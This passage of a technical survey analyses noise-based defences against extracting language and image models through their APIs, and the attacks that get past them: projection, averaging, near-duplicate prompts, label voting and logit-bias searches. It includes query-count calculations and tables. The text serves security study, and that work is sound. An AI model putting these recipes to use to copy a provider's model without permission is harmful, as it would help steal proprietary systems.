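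Taking the seed from the hidden state has a practical weakness that Boyle and colleagues don't discuss. Rounding in a server's arithmetic can vary with the other requests it is processing, so the same prompt may produce slightly different hidden states. A cryptographic function turns even a tiny difference into unrelated noise, so repeated queries would sometimes return fresh noise, which averaging would reduce. A provider can avoid this by hashing the text of the whole prompt instead, an option that Boyle and colleagues mention for providers who don't want the seed to depend on the model.

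### Tests on Mistral-7B

Boyle and colleagues queried Mistral-7B with 10,000 prompts, each a random pair of tokens, and looked for the drop in the singular values that reveals the model's hidden width. They first added a constant to a random half of the logits. With a constant of 0.1, the drop at 4,096 was still sharp. At 0.5 it was a slight bend, and at 1.0 and 2.0 it disappeared. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a quarter or half of the logits also hid the width.

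Some other kinds of noise failed to hide the model's width. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 didn't hide it, even though it made the model's output much worse. Another method sorted the Gaussian noise so that the highest logit got the highest noise value, which kept the tokens in their original order. The sorted noise by itself revealed the width, because the order of the logits carries so much information about the hidden state.

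Their preferred method, softplus-then-perturb, multiplies the logits by a number α between 1 and 4, then applies softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) before adding noise. Softplus hardly changes large positive numbers but brings large negative ones close to zero. With α = 2, the cat photo's logits of 3, 2, 1 and −2 become 6.00, 4.02, 2.13 and 0.02. The likely answers are further apart, so noise of a given size changes their order less often.

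| Change to the logits | Hides the width? | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.78% |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of scores | Yes | 55.28% |
| Gaussian noise on half of scores | Yes | 53.65% |
| Softplus alone | No | 57.78% |
| Softplus, then +1 on a quarter of scores | No | 56.67% |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter of scores | Yes | 56.55% |

Softplus alone fails because an attacker can undo it exactly. Boyle and colleagues could partly undo both steps when a constant followed the softplus, and in one setting they estimated the width at 3,600. None of their attacks worked when Gaussian noise followed the softplus.

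MMLU accuracy stays high, but the probabilities change substantially. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged 3.27 between the original and altered outputs with softplus and Gaussian noise, compared with 0.12 for Gaussian noise alone on the same share of scores. The altered outputs are therefore still useful to a customer who only wants the most likely answer, but much less useful to one who needs calibrated probabilities.

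Softplus also makes the logits of likely tokens easier to recover and those of unlikely tokens much harder, though Boyle and colleagues don't calculate how many answers each takes. With α = 2, a small change in the cat logit changes its returned score by twice as much, so an attacker who knows α needs a quarter as many answers to estimate it with the same precision as without softplus. For the truck logit, the returned score changes by 0.036 times as much, so an equally precise estimate takes about 770 times as many answers.

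#### The averaging test

Boyle and colleagues also averaged up to 50 tables of answers, using noise that added 2 to a random half of the scores. When they drew this noise independently each time they repeated the same prompts, the width became visible at around 40 tables. Averaging over 40 answers reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.16, which fits their single-answer tests, where the width was obvious at a standard deviation of 0.05 and barely visible at 0.25.

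Keyed noise still hid the width when Boyle and colleagues averaged 50 tables, the most they tried. Each table came from a new set of random prompts, so the attacker was averaging the logits of unrelated prompts. This shrinks the differences between the clean logits as fast as it shrinks the noise, so averaging 50 tables leaves the attacker no better off than using one. Boyle and colleagues suspect something similar, attributing the result to signal lost by averaging different tables. The test therefore doesn't measure how well keyed noise resists averaging over near-duplicate prompts. An attacker would also learn more from 500,000 prompts by stacking the answers in one long table than by averaging them.

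### The repeat count when the attacker knows the space

Caliber's bound allows the clean logits to be any K numbers. The following derivation shows that an attacker who knows the h-dimensional space containing them can do better. The derivation is new and does not appear in Wang et al. or Boyle et al.

Take the tiny model with one hidden number again, and suppose that σ = 1 and the API returns 3.9, 1.2, 0.3 and −2.6 for the cat photo. No value of a gives exactly these logits. The value that comes closest is

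a = (3·3.9 + 2·1.2 + 1·0.3 + 2·2.6)/18 = 1.09

where 18 is the sum of the squares of 3, 2, 1 and −2. The corrected logits are 3.27, 2.18, 1.09 and −2.18, much closer to the truth than the noisy ones. Moving a noisy answer to the nearest point in the space is called projection. It removes all the noise that points out of the space. On average, the total squared error falls from 4 to 1, because only one of the four directions is left.

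With K logits in an h-dimensional space, h directions of noise remain. The average of M fresh answers has noise variance σ²/M in each direction, so projecting it leaves a total squared error of hσ²/M. Divided among K scores, that is

hσ²/(KM)

No estimator can guarantee less. Measured along h perpendicular directions inside the space, the average still has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ²/M. The other K − h directions contain only noise, which is independent of the rest and so reveals nothing about the logits. The proof of Caliber's bound then applies with h unknown numbers in place of K, and the minimum becomes

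M ≥ (h/K) · v/v_use

For Mistral-7B, h/K is 0.128, so the attacker needs about 7.8 times fewer queries. The table uses v = 1, where the original bound gives 20 and 100 answers.

| Model | h | K | Error left in a single answer | M for v_use = 0.05 | M for v_use = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.128 | 3 | 13 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 0.256 | 6 | 26 |

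The fourth column matters most for keyed noise, since projection works even when the attacker has only one answer to each prompt. Repeats don't reduce the error, as Proposition 2(ii) states, but an attacker who knows the space Mistral-7B's logits lie in can reduce it from v to 0.128v by projecting, without repeats or near-duplicates. With GPT-2 Small, a single projected answer is more accurate than the average of 20 unprojected ones.

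Projection helps less, or not at all, when a model has few classes. The standard ResNet-110 design for CIFAR-100 computes its 100 logits from 64 features, so projection reduces the number of answers needed from 20 to 13. In the language-model tests by Wang and colleagues, the model returned only the logits of the possible answer letters. Projection doesn't help there because K is far smaller than h.

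The formula assumes that every logit gets noise. Boyle and colleagues sometimes left three quarters of the logits unchanged, which gives much weaker protection once the attacker knows the space that the clean logits lie in. For Mistral-7B, one such answer contains about 24,000 exact logits and 8,000 noisy ones, while the hidden state has only 4,096 unknown numbers. Apart from rare coincidences, a wrong hidden state would match fewer than 4,096 of the exact logits. With exact arithmetic, a single answer therefore determines all the clean logits, though the attacker still has to find the hidden state that matches the 24,000 exact ones.

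### Learning the space from noisy answers

The attacker must first identify the space. With clean logits, this takes slightly more than h prompts. If Caliber's detector is slow to flag an account, about 4,100 clean answers would be enough to identify Mistral-7B's space.

An attacker can combine noisy logits from many different prompts to find the space that the clean logits lie in. For every pair of tokens, the attacker multiplies the two noisy logits on each prompt and averages the products over all prompts. The noise in the two logits is independent and has mean zero, so it averages out and leaves the average product of the clean logits. These averages show how the clean logits vary together, which determines the space. When a token is paired with itself, the average includes an extra σ², but this is the same for every token and doesn't change the directions that span the space.

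Keyed noise doesn't prevent any of this, because the calculation uses each prompt only once.

The number of prompts depends on how strongly the logits vary along each direction. Call the variance along one direction λ². By a standard result in random-matrix theory, the attacker begins to detect the direction when the number of prompts N exceeds

K·(σ²/λ²)²

For Mistral-7B, with the same noise variance on every score, this gives:

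| Different prompts N | Weakest detectable direction, λ²/σ² |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.79 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 |
| 3.2 million | 0.10 |

With 10,000 prompts, the number Boyle and colleagues used in their main tests, an attacker misses any direction in which the clean logits vary less than 1.79 times as much as the noise. If many directions are this weak, the singular values no longer drop at 4,096 and the attacker can't find the width. Boyle and colleagues also tried robust PCA, which separates a low-dimensional table from large errors in a few of its entries, but it did no better. For a table with 10,000 rows, the method's mathematical guarantee covers only widths far below 4,096, so this result is little evidence about what an attacker with more prompts could recover.

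An attacker who wants the logits doesn't need the exact width or the weak directions. Keeping a direction adds σ² of noise to the total squared error of one answer, while leaving it out adds λ² on average. Only directions with λ² greater than σ² are worth keeping, and 32,000 prompts are enough to start detecting all of them. Estimating the weakest of these accurately takes about ten times as many. An attacker can therefore learn the useful part of the space even when noise hides the model's width.

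A few hundred thousand prompts is a lot for one user but not for an organised effort to copy a model. The distillation campaigns that Wang and colleagues cite involved more than 16 million interactions. The attacker also needs to send these prompts only once per model and can then project the answer to every later prompt. The bigger obstacle is that the calculation needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which commercial APIs rarely return.

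Answers to different prompts may have more in common than a shared final layer implies. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a table with one row for each opening text and columns for the logits after each possible continuation. If this table has low rank, an attacker can calculate the logits after one opening by combining answers about other openings. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the table was roughly low-rank, but doubling the rank of the approximation reduced its error by only about 7%.

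Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a model efficiently from such answers, even if the returned logits contain small errors. Their proof assumes that the approximation improves much faster with rank than it did in OLMo 2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 may also be larger than the errors the proof allows. So the theorem doesn't show that this attack would defeat keyed noise today.

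### Finding near-duplicates

Projection reduces the error in each answer by a fixed factor. The attacker still needs near-duplicate queries to reduce it further under keyed noise, but only about 3 instead of 20 in the earlier Mistral-7B example.

Near-duplicates of an image are easy to find. A CIFAR photo consists of 3,072 colour values, each on a scale with 256 steps. Changing one value by one step gives a new input that looks the same, and there are more than 3,000 ways to do it. Changing two values gives millions. Such changes probably have little effect on the output. In Aithal and Li's measurements on CIFAR-10, adding rather than subtracting a faint pattern changed a probability by 2×10⁻⁴ on average. With noise of 0.01 on each probability, even the average of 100 near-duplicates would have an error five times that size. Near-duplicates are therefore almost as good as exact repeats, because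 of the same tiny score differences that meant Aithal and Li's attack needed so many queries.

Researchers have tested this kind of averaging against watermarks for image classifiers. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proposed an attack that makes three randomly altered copies of each photo, averages the model's answers and trains the surrogate on the result. The attack targets DAWN, a defence that gives the wrong label for some inputs so that the owner can later recognise a surrogate by its mistakes. DAWN ties each wrong label to one particular input, so altered copies of that photo usually get the right label.

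*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Without averaging, surrogates reproduced DAWN's watermark 49.1% of the time. Averaging reduced this to 6.5%, while the surrogate's accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 85.1%. The alterations therefore removed most of the planted errors without spoiling the useful labels. These results are for labels, not logits, but an attacker averaging out keyed noise also needs alterations that remove the noise without spoiling the logits.

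Averaging didn't weaken Xu and colleagues' own watermark. Surrogates reproduced it 65.0% of the time without averaging and 68.8% with averaging. Their method changes an answer more when the input's features resemble those of a watermark image. Near-duplicates have similar features, so their answers change in similar ways and averaging doesn't cancel the changes. A provider could also give similar inputs similar noise, but attackers could then subtract one answer from another to cancel the noise they share, as they can with noise seeded by the last few tokens. If the noise instead changes with every small edit, attackers can average it out.

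Text offers fewer tiny changes, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Under Boyle and colleagues' scheme, any edit gives new noise, even an extra space, but it may also change the logits. Nikolaou and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in their delimiters, and the closest hidden states in Mistral-7B's last layer were 2.3 apart in one test and 4.4 in another. These distances don't measure how far the logits moved, which also depends on the layer that converts hidden states to logits.

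An attacker can check whether a reworded prompt is close enough by comparing its noisy answer with the original's. If the clean logits are the same, the squared difference per score averages 2σ². With 32,000 scores, this average varies by chance by only about 0.016σ², so one pair of answers is enough to reveal a typical logit shift of about 0.18σ or more. The attacker can then discard the prompts that fail and average the rest. This calculation is new and assumes independent noise on every score. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Boyle and colleagues measured how many rewordings would pass, or how much of the remaining shift those rewordings would share.

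## APIs that return labels, sampled tokens or a few log-probabilities

An attacker who gets only labels or sampled tokens can still repeat a query and count the answers, but the number of repeats needed depends on both the noise and how often each answer appears.

### Voting on noisy labels

Wang and colleagues also tested Caliber on an API that returns only a label. The provider adds Gaussian noise to the logits and returns the class with the highest noisy logit. For a ResNet-110 with a clean accuracy of 64.0% on CIFAR-100, they chose enough noise to lower the returned labels' accuracy to about 47%. A surrogate trained on one noisy label per photo reached 44.9%, compared with 60.5% without the defence.

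An attacker can query each photo M times and keep the most frequent label. Going from M = 1 to M = 64 raised label accuracy from 47.3% to 63.1%, close to the clean model's. Surrogate accuracy rose from 44.9% to 56.0%, recovering 11.1 of the 15.6 points lost. Wang and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap. One possible reason is that label accuracy doesn't account for photos the clean model gets wrong, where the vote may settle on a different wrong label.

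Noise of this kind can affect a label only by changing it, so honest customers get some wrong answers. It may also leave a model cheap to copy. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, copied simple linear classifiers from their labels alone. Without a defence, most took $0.09 worth of queries at Amazon's prices. When the provider flipped labels at random with a fixed probability, the cost rose about fortyfold, but only to $3.65.

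### Why the vote finds the clean label

If the noise on each class is independent and has the same distribution, the clean top label is the most frequent one. This doesn't follow just from the fact that π, the probability that the clean label survives the noise, is always above 1/K. With 100 classes, a label could win 2% of the time, which is above 1/K, and still lose the vote to one that wins 5%. The result needs a different argument.

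Whenever the noise gives dog the highest score, swapping the noise values for cat and dog produces an equally likely outcome in which cat has the highest score, because cat gets the noise that put dog on top and has a higher logit. Cat therefore comes out on top at least as often as dog. In some other outcomes, cat has the highest score both before and after the swap, so it comes out on top strictly more often. The same holds for any other class in place of dog, and for any amount of noise.

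The argument fails if some classes get more noise than others. Suppose the provider leaves the cat logit alone and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the other three. Cat then wins only 22% of the time, and dog, the highest of the other classes, gets the largest share of the remaining 78%. More votes therefore make the attacker more confident in dog, the wrong label. Voting also fails if the noise is fixed for each input, because every exact repeat returns the same label.

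With σ = 1 on every class, the answer is cat 73% of the time, dog 22% and fox 5%. By a new calculation, 18 votes are enough to put cat first with an error rate below 1%, if the attacker breaks ties at random. Averaging noisy scores takes 11 answers to rank cat above dog with the same reliability. In a close contest between two classes, voting takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many answers as averaging. If the logits differ by 0.1, that means about 1,700 votes or 1,080 noisy scores. Photos with such small margins probably account for much of the accuracy still missing at M = 64.

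Fresh noise also reveals how far the top class leads, which clean labels hide. Without noise, the API returns "cat" every time, whether cat leads by 0.1 or by 10, but with noise, cat wins more often when its lead is larger. If there are only two classes and cat leads by 1.0, it wins 76% of the time when σ = 1. An attacker who knows σ can estimate the lead from the observed share of cat labels. The standard error is 0.19 with 100 labels, compared with 0.14 with 100 pairs of noisy scores. Someone copying the model could train a surrogate on these shares instead of on the winning label alone, but Wang and colleagues don't test this attack.

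### Sampled text is a noisy label

Sampled tokens are noisy labels even when the provider adds no noise as a defence. Sampling a token with its softmax probability gives the same distribution as adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and returning the token with the largest total. Gumbel noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). *FlashSampling* (2026) traces this result, the Gumbel-max trick, to work by Gumbel in 1954, and uses it to sample tokens without calculating the softmax. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) surveys its other uses in machine learning.

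The proof is short, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a version of it. Token k wins with a total of x if its own noise is x − z_k and every other total is below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others, and adding up over x, gives

P(k wins) = ∫ exp(z_k − x) · exp(−Z·e^(−x)) dx, where Z = exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into exp(z_k) times the integral of exp(−Zt) from zero to infinity. The second integral equals 1/Z, so the result is exp(z_k)/Z, the softmax probability.

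Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so a text-only API behaves like a label-only API with slightly more noise than in the σ = 1 example. Dividing the logits by a temperature T before sampling has the same effect as multiplying the noise by T. At temperature zero there is no noise, and the API always returns the top token. A provider may also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, which is equivalent to setting their logits to minus infinity. Repeated queries then can't recover the original logits of those tokens.

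### What counting costs

Suppose a token has probability p and the attacker collects M independent samples of the next token. The share of samples that contain the token has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/M. A small error in p changes ln p by that error divided by p, so the variance of the estimated log-probability is about (1 − p)/(pM). Setting this equal to δ², where δ is the standard error the attacker will accept, gives

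M ≈ (1 − p)/(pδ²)

For δ = 0.1, a token with p = 0.3 takes about 233 samples and one with p = 0.001 takes about 100,000. The expected number of times the token appears, M·p, equals (1 − p)/δ², so the attacker needs to see a rare token about 100 times.

| Token | Probability | Samples for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.662 | 51 |
| Dog | 0.244 | 310 |
| Fox | 0.090 | 1,016 |
| Truck | 0.0045 | 22,300 |

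The same samples can be used for all four tokens, so the rarest one determines how many are needed. Covering a full vocabulary takes far more, since a token with a probability of one in 100 million would need 10 billion samples. With Gaussian noise on returned scores, every score takes the same 100σ² repeats, however rare its token is.

The formula also matches the Cramér–Rao limit. One sample carries Fisher information of p/(1 − p) about ln p, so counting is as efficient as any method can be when M is large and the attacker knows nothing about how the probabilities relate to one another. The formula isn't a minimax bound like Caliber's, because no finite number of repeats guarantees a given error in every log-probability. For any M, some tokens can be so rare that M samples will almost certainly miss them.

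A guarantee is possible for the probabilities themselves. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*, measure error by adding up the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. For a fixed number of classes K and large M, the minimax risk approaches

√(2(K − 1)/(πM))

and the observed shares attain it. Solving for a total error of 0.1 gives about 190 samples for 4 classes, 6,300 for 100 classes and 2 million for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If M grows more slowly than K, no estimator can drive the worst-case error to zero.

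The next token is usually much more predictable than this worst case, so Han and colleagues' result for distributions of limited entropy may be more relevant. If the entropy is at most H (measured with natural logarithms) and the number of possible tokens is unlimited, the minimax risk with M samples approaches H/ln M. Counting has twice that risk. A better method treats rarely seen tokens as if they had probability zero, and does about as well with M samples as counting does with M². If the estimates must add up to 1, counting is minimax again. The attacker still learns almost nothing about rare tokens, because their probabilities barely affect the total error.

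### Searching with a logit bias

Some APIs accept a logit bias, a number that the customer chooses and the server adds to a token's logit before picking the answer. Customers use it to encourage or prevent certain words. An attacker can use it to measure a logit without seeing any scores. At temperature zero, fox starts to beat cat once its bias exceeds 2.0, the gap between their logits. If the gap is somewhere between 0 and B, the attacker tries a bias of B/2, sees which token wins, and keeps the half that must contain the gap. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes this search, and Carlini and colleagues prove that it finds the gap to within δ in at most about

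log₂(B/δ)

queries. With B = 100, an error of 0.1 takes 10 queries and an error of 0.01 takes 14. Every extra query halves the error, whereas averaging takes four times as many repeats.

Carlini and colleagues also found ways to learn about several tokens at once. If the API returns the top five log-probabilities, the attacker can push four tokens into the top five and compare each with the normal top token. If it returns only a label, the attacker can bias hundreds of tokens in the same query, and the winner's total must then be higher than all the others. Choosing biases that give each token a similar chance of winning makes each answer more informative. Their tests gave these averages:

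| What the API returns | Attack | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with the top token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Label only | Separate search for each token | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Label only | Bias many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

They compared the label-only attacks with a lower bound on queries based on the information in each answer, which is at most 8.2 bits if a query can bias 300 tokens. For logits spread evenly and independently over a range of 100, learning each one to 18 bits takes at least 3.0 queries per logit, so their best attack is close to the limit. Real logits aren't independent, which helps the attacker. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) calculate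 that about 4,600 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277 log-probabilities capture the same information as the full set.

#### What fresh noise does to the search

Halving the interval works only if every answer is reliable. When the noise is fresh on each query, a token that should narrowly lose sometimes wins, and a single wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half that contains the gap.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this problem as a row of n coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The task is to find where the probability of heads crosses a target, to within a tolerance η. Here each coin is a possible bias, and heads means that the biased token wins. Karp and Kleinberg had shown that the task requires on the order of log(n)/η² flips. For a 50% target, small η and large n, Gretta and Price's algorithm takes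 roughly ln(n)/(2η²) flips.

The tolerance η is a difference in probability, so the attacker has to convert it into a difference in logits. If σ = 1 and only two tokens can win, moving the bias by 0.1 near the crossing point changes the probability by 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 possible biases between 0 and 100, Gretta and Price's leading term comes to about 4,300 queries.

That figure allows for the worst case, in which answers are almost evenly split at every bias. Logits are easier to search, because a token whose bias is 3 too high wins 98% of the time. The attacker can get close to the crossing point with a short search, then uses most of the remaining queries to measure it precisely. That measurement takes about πσ²/δ² answers for Gaussian noise and about 4/δ² for tokens sampled at temperature 1.

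The next table applies these formulas to the gap of 5.0 between cat and truck. The counts are new calculations that assume the attacker raises both tokens far above all others where the interface allows it. The noisy rows leave out the short initial search. δ is the maximum error in the first row and the standard error in the others.

| Interface | Queries for δ = 0.1 | Queries for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
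| Exact label, logit bias | 10 | 14 |
| Noisy scores, σ = 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Noisy label, σ = 1, logit bias | 314 | 31,400 |
| Sampled token, logit bias | 400 | 40,000 |
| Sampled token, no logit bias | 22,600 | 2.3 million |

With fresh noise, the number of queries therefore grows as 1/δ² instead of log(1/δ). The logit bias still helps, because it lets the attacker make a rare token common before counting it. A temperature setting, which Carlini and colleagues mention as another possible leak, has a similar but weaker effect. In this example, sampling at a temperature of 2 instead of 1 would reduce the 22,600 samples in the last row to about 10,800.

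#### Restrictions since 2024

According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), OpenAI's API has not let a logit bias affect the list of top log-probabilities since March 2024. This blocks the attack that needed the fewest queries in Carlini and colleagues' tests, but not the search that uses only labels. Nazir and colleagues describe how an attacker can still combine that search with the log-probability of the token that ranks first without any bias. In the cat example, fox needs a bias of 2.0 to tie with cat, which has a log-probability of −0.41, so fox has a log-probability of −2.41.

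Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. If the API returns exact labels, an attacker could then ban each top token in turn to learn how the tokens rank, but not the gaps between their logits. The attacker could learn more from sampled text, because banning common tokens makes rare ones appear more often.

### Variation in deployed services

Many services still return some log-probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five, xAI returned eight and the others returned 20. These endpoints served all of xAI's available models, several from OpenAI, and open models from the Qwen, Gemma,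 Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Providers can change their policies at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

The returned values vary even when nobody adds noise. One cause is server rounding, which can also disturb keyed noise. Another is that successive requests may go to different types of hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. They plot these fluctuations but don't give a single number for their size.

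They used averaging to separate the fluctuations from real changes to a model. In controlled tests on five open models, they averaged ten answers from the original model and ten from an altered copy, then compared the averages for each token. The overall area under the ROC curve was 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The method could detect a single step of additional training. To monitor live services, they queried 189 endpoints every hour and compared consecutive windows of 24 answers.

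For an attacker, this variation acts like a small amount of fresh noise. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 24 answers makes them about five times smaller. But answers collected within a short time may share the same server and similar traffic, in which case their errors don't fully cancel. The average also may not equal the logits that any one machine would compute. Because the lists are short, a token can appear in some answers and drop out of others, and averaging only the answers that include it would overestimate its probability. Chauvin and colleagues fill each gap with the lowest log-probability in that answer, which is an upper limit on the missing value.

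The effect of the variation depends on the attack. Variation much smaller than 0.1 hardly affects an attack that reads a top token's log-probability to one decimal place. A search with a logit bias also works normally until the remaining interval is about as wide as the variation. After that, reaching precision δ takes on the order of 1/δ² queries.

The attack that lowers one token's logit by 1 is much more sensitive to noise. For a token with p = 0.001, the bias changes the top token's log-probability by only 0.0006. If natural variation in that log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.01, measuring p to within 10% would take about 50,000 queries with the bias and 50,000 without it.

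Attackers who spread their repeated queries over a long period also risk averaging answers from different models. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 likely changes in a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or roughly one change per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of these affected open models, whose users might expect the service to stay the same.

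## From one input to a copied model

Someone copying a model needs a surrogate that answers new inputs well, not accurate logits for any particular input. Wang and colleagues therefore tested how much Caliber's noise harms a surrogate, first with one noisy answer per input and then with several.

### Surrogates trained on single noisy answers

For the image test, they trained a ResNet-110, the teacher, on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training photos. The attacker got the other half without labels, queried the teacher once with each photo, and trained a new network from scratch to match the 100 noisy scores it returned. This surrogate was either the smaller ResNet-56, another ResNet-110, or VGG-16, which is about eight times as large. They set the noise so that the teacher would keep about 95%, 85% or 75% of its clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test photos.

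| Model | No noise | 95% setting | 85% setting | 75% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, as a flagged account sees it | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-56 surrogate | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-110 surrogate | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| VGG-16 surrogate | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

At the 75% setting, the noise lowered the teacher's accuracy by 16.8 points but the surrogates' by only 8.6 to 10.8. Training across many photos therefore recovered roughly 40% of the lost accuracy without repeating any query. All three surrogates were more accurate than the answers they were trained on.

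Another training method might remove more of the noise's effect. These surrogates learned to match softmax probabilities, in which the noise doesn't fully cancel out no matter how many photos the attacker has. Fitting the noisy logits directly would avoid that problem. Wang and colleagues tested only standard distillation, at one temperature, with photos much like the teacher's own training data.

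The language-model test used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that scores 72.0% on MMLU, as the teacher. The attacker sent it 12,042 exam questions, collected noisy scores for the answer letters, and used them to fine-tune three smaller Qwen2.5 models. These students could already answer many of the questions, so the attack is best measured by how many points they gained.

| Student | Accuracy before the attack | Gain, no noise | Gain, 95% setting | Gain, 85% setting | Gain, 75% setting |
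|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | +7.0 | +4.8 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | +3.1 | +2.7 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | +3.6 | +3.7 | +1.5 | −1.3 |

At the 75% setting, the teacher's visible accuracy fell to 53.1%. The two larger students already scored higher than that before the attack, so it isn't surprising that they learned nothing from it. The smallest student started below 53.1% and kept a third of its gain. The accuracies come from 2,000 questions, and Wang and colleagues treat only the overall drop from no noise to the 75% setting as clear. They didn't repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.

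### Why the bound doesn't carry over

A simple model, worked out here as a new example, shows how a copier can remove noise without repeating anything. Suppose the target computes a single score as a weighted sum of 1,000 input features. The attacker knows this but doesn't know the weights. Each answer is

y_i = w_1·x_i1 + … + w_1000·x_i1000 + ε_i

where the errors ε_i are independent and have variance σ². The attacker sends 100,000 different inputs, once each, and chooses the weights that minimise the total squared difference between the predicted scores and the answers.

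The 100,000 clean scores depend on only 1,000 unknown numbers, so they lie in a 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space. Fitting the weights projects the noisy answers onto that subspace. The same operation removed most of the noise from Mistral-7B's logits, but there it worked across the tokens in one answer, and here it works across inputs. Only 1,000 directions of noise remain, each with variance σ², so the mean squared error per input is

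1,000σ²/100,000 = 0.01σ²

An attacker who instead averaged repeats would need 100 for each input, or ten million queries, to get all 100,000 scores this accurately.

Caliber's lower bound still holds, because it covers an attacker who sees answers to one input and knows nothing that connects its logits to those of other inputs. In the example, answers to other inputs also help the attacker estimate the weights and therefore the score. Limiting repeated queries wouldn't affect the attacker in the example, and neither would fixing the noise for each input, since different inputs would still get independent errors.

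Noise still increases the number of queries needed. Without it, 1,000 suitable queries determine all the weights exactly, whereas reaching a squared error of 0.01σ² with noise takes 100,000, or 100 times as many. That factor is σ² divided by the accepted squared error, as in the bound for one input. But here it multiplies the smallest number of queries that could copy the model without noise, and the attacker can use the extra queries on new inputs, so an attacker who already planned to send 100,000 queries doesn't need any more.

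Neural networks are harder to fit than a weighted sum of known form. A ResNet-56 has hundreds of thousands of parameters, so when it trains on 25,000 photos, it can fit some of the noise along with the pattern. This is probably one reason the surrogates in the image test recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### When repeating helps

Wang and colleagues then let the attacker query each photo M times and train a surrogate on the average of the answers. They kept the same 25,000 photos and the 75% setting. In this run, a surrogate trained without noise reached 60.5%.

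| Repeat count M | Total queries | Surrogate accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 54.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 56.9% | 66% |
| 8 | 200,000 | 59.2% | 88% |
| 16 | 400,000 | 60.4% | 99% |

With input-fixed noise, 16 repeats gave 50.3%, which differs from the single-answer result only by the variation between training runs. With fresh noise, Wang and colleagues estimate that an essentially clean surrogate requires about 16 times the original query budget, and a usable one four to eight times.

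Sixteen queries per photo is an experimental result, not a value of v/v_use. The attacker could stop there because the remaining noise mattered little compared with the surrogate's other errors. The result also applies only to an attacker limited to 25,000 photos. An attacker with 400,000 different photos could have sent each one once, and the experiment doesn't show which approach would have worked better.

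*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. It adds Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings, the internal features from which the model computes its answers, so that the owner can recognise copies later. The owner estimates the mutual information between the protected model's embeddings and those of a suspect model, and treats a high value as evidence of copying. On CIFAR-100, the noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, from 80.5% to 79.9%.

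They fixed the total number of queries, apparently at a tenth of the size of the training set, so each repeat meant one fewer query for new inputs. Querying each input once produced a surrogate with 73.0% accuracy. Querying half as many inputs twice each gave 51.3%, and querying a tenth as many ten times each gave 17.2%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is inherently inefficient, but their test can't support a claim that broad. The noise did so little damage that averaging had almost nothing to repair, yet the attacker gave up as much as 90% of the inputs to do it. A surrogate trained on so few inputs would probably have done badly even without noise, and they don't report that comparison. They ran the test out of concern that averaging might weaken the ownership check, but they measured only the surrogates' accuracy and don't say whether the check still worked on them.

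Their main observation does hold in the weighted-sum example. The next table, a new calculation, shows the mean squared error on new inputs for different ways of splitting the same 100,000 queries between repeats and distinct inputs, when the features are independent and Gaussian.

| Repeats of each input | Distinct inputs | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
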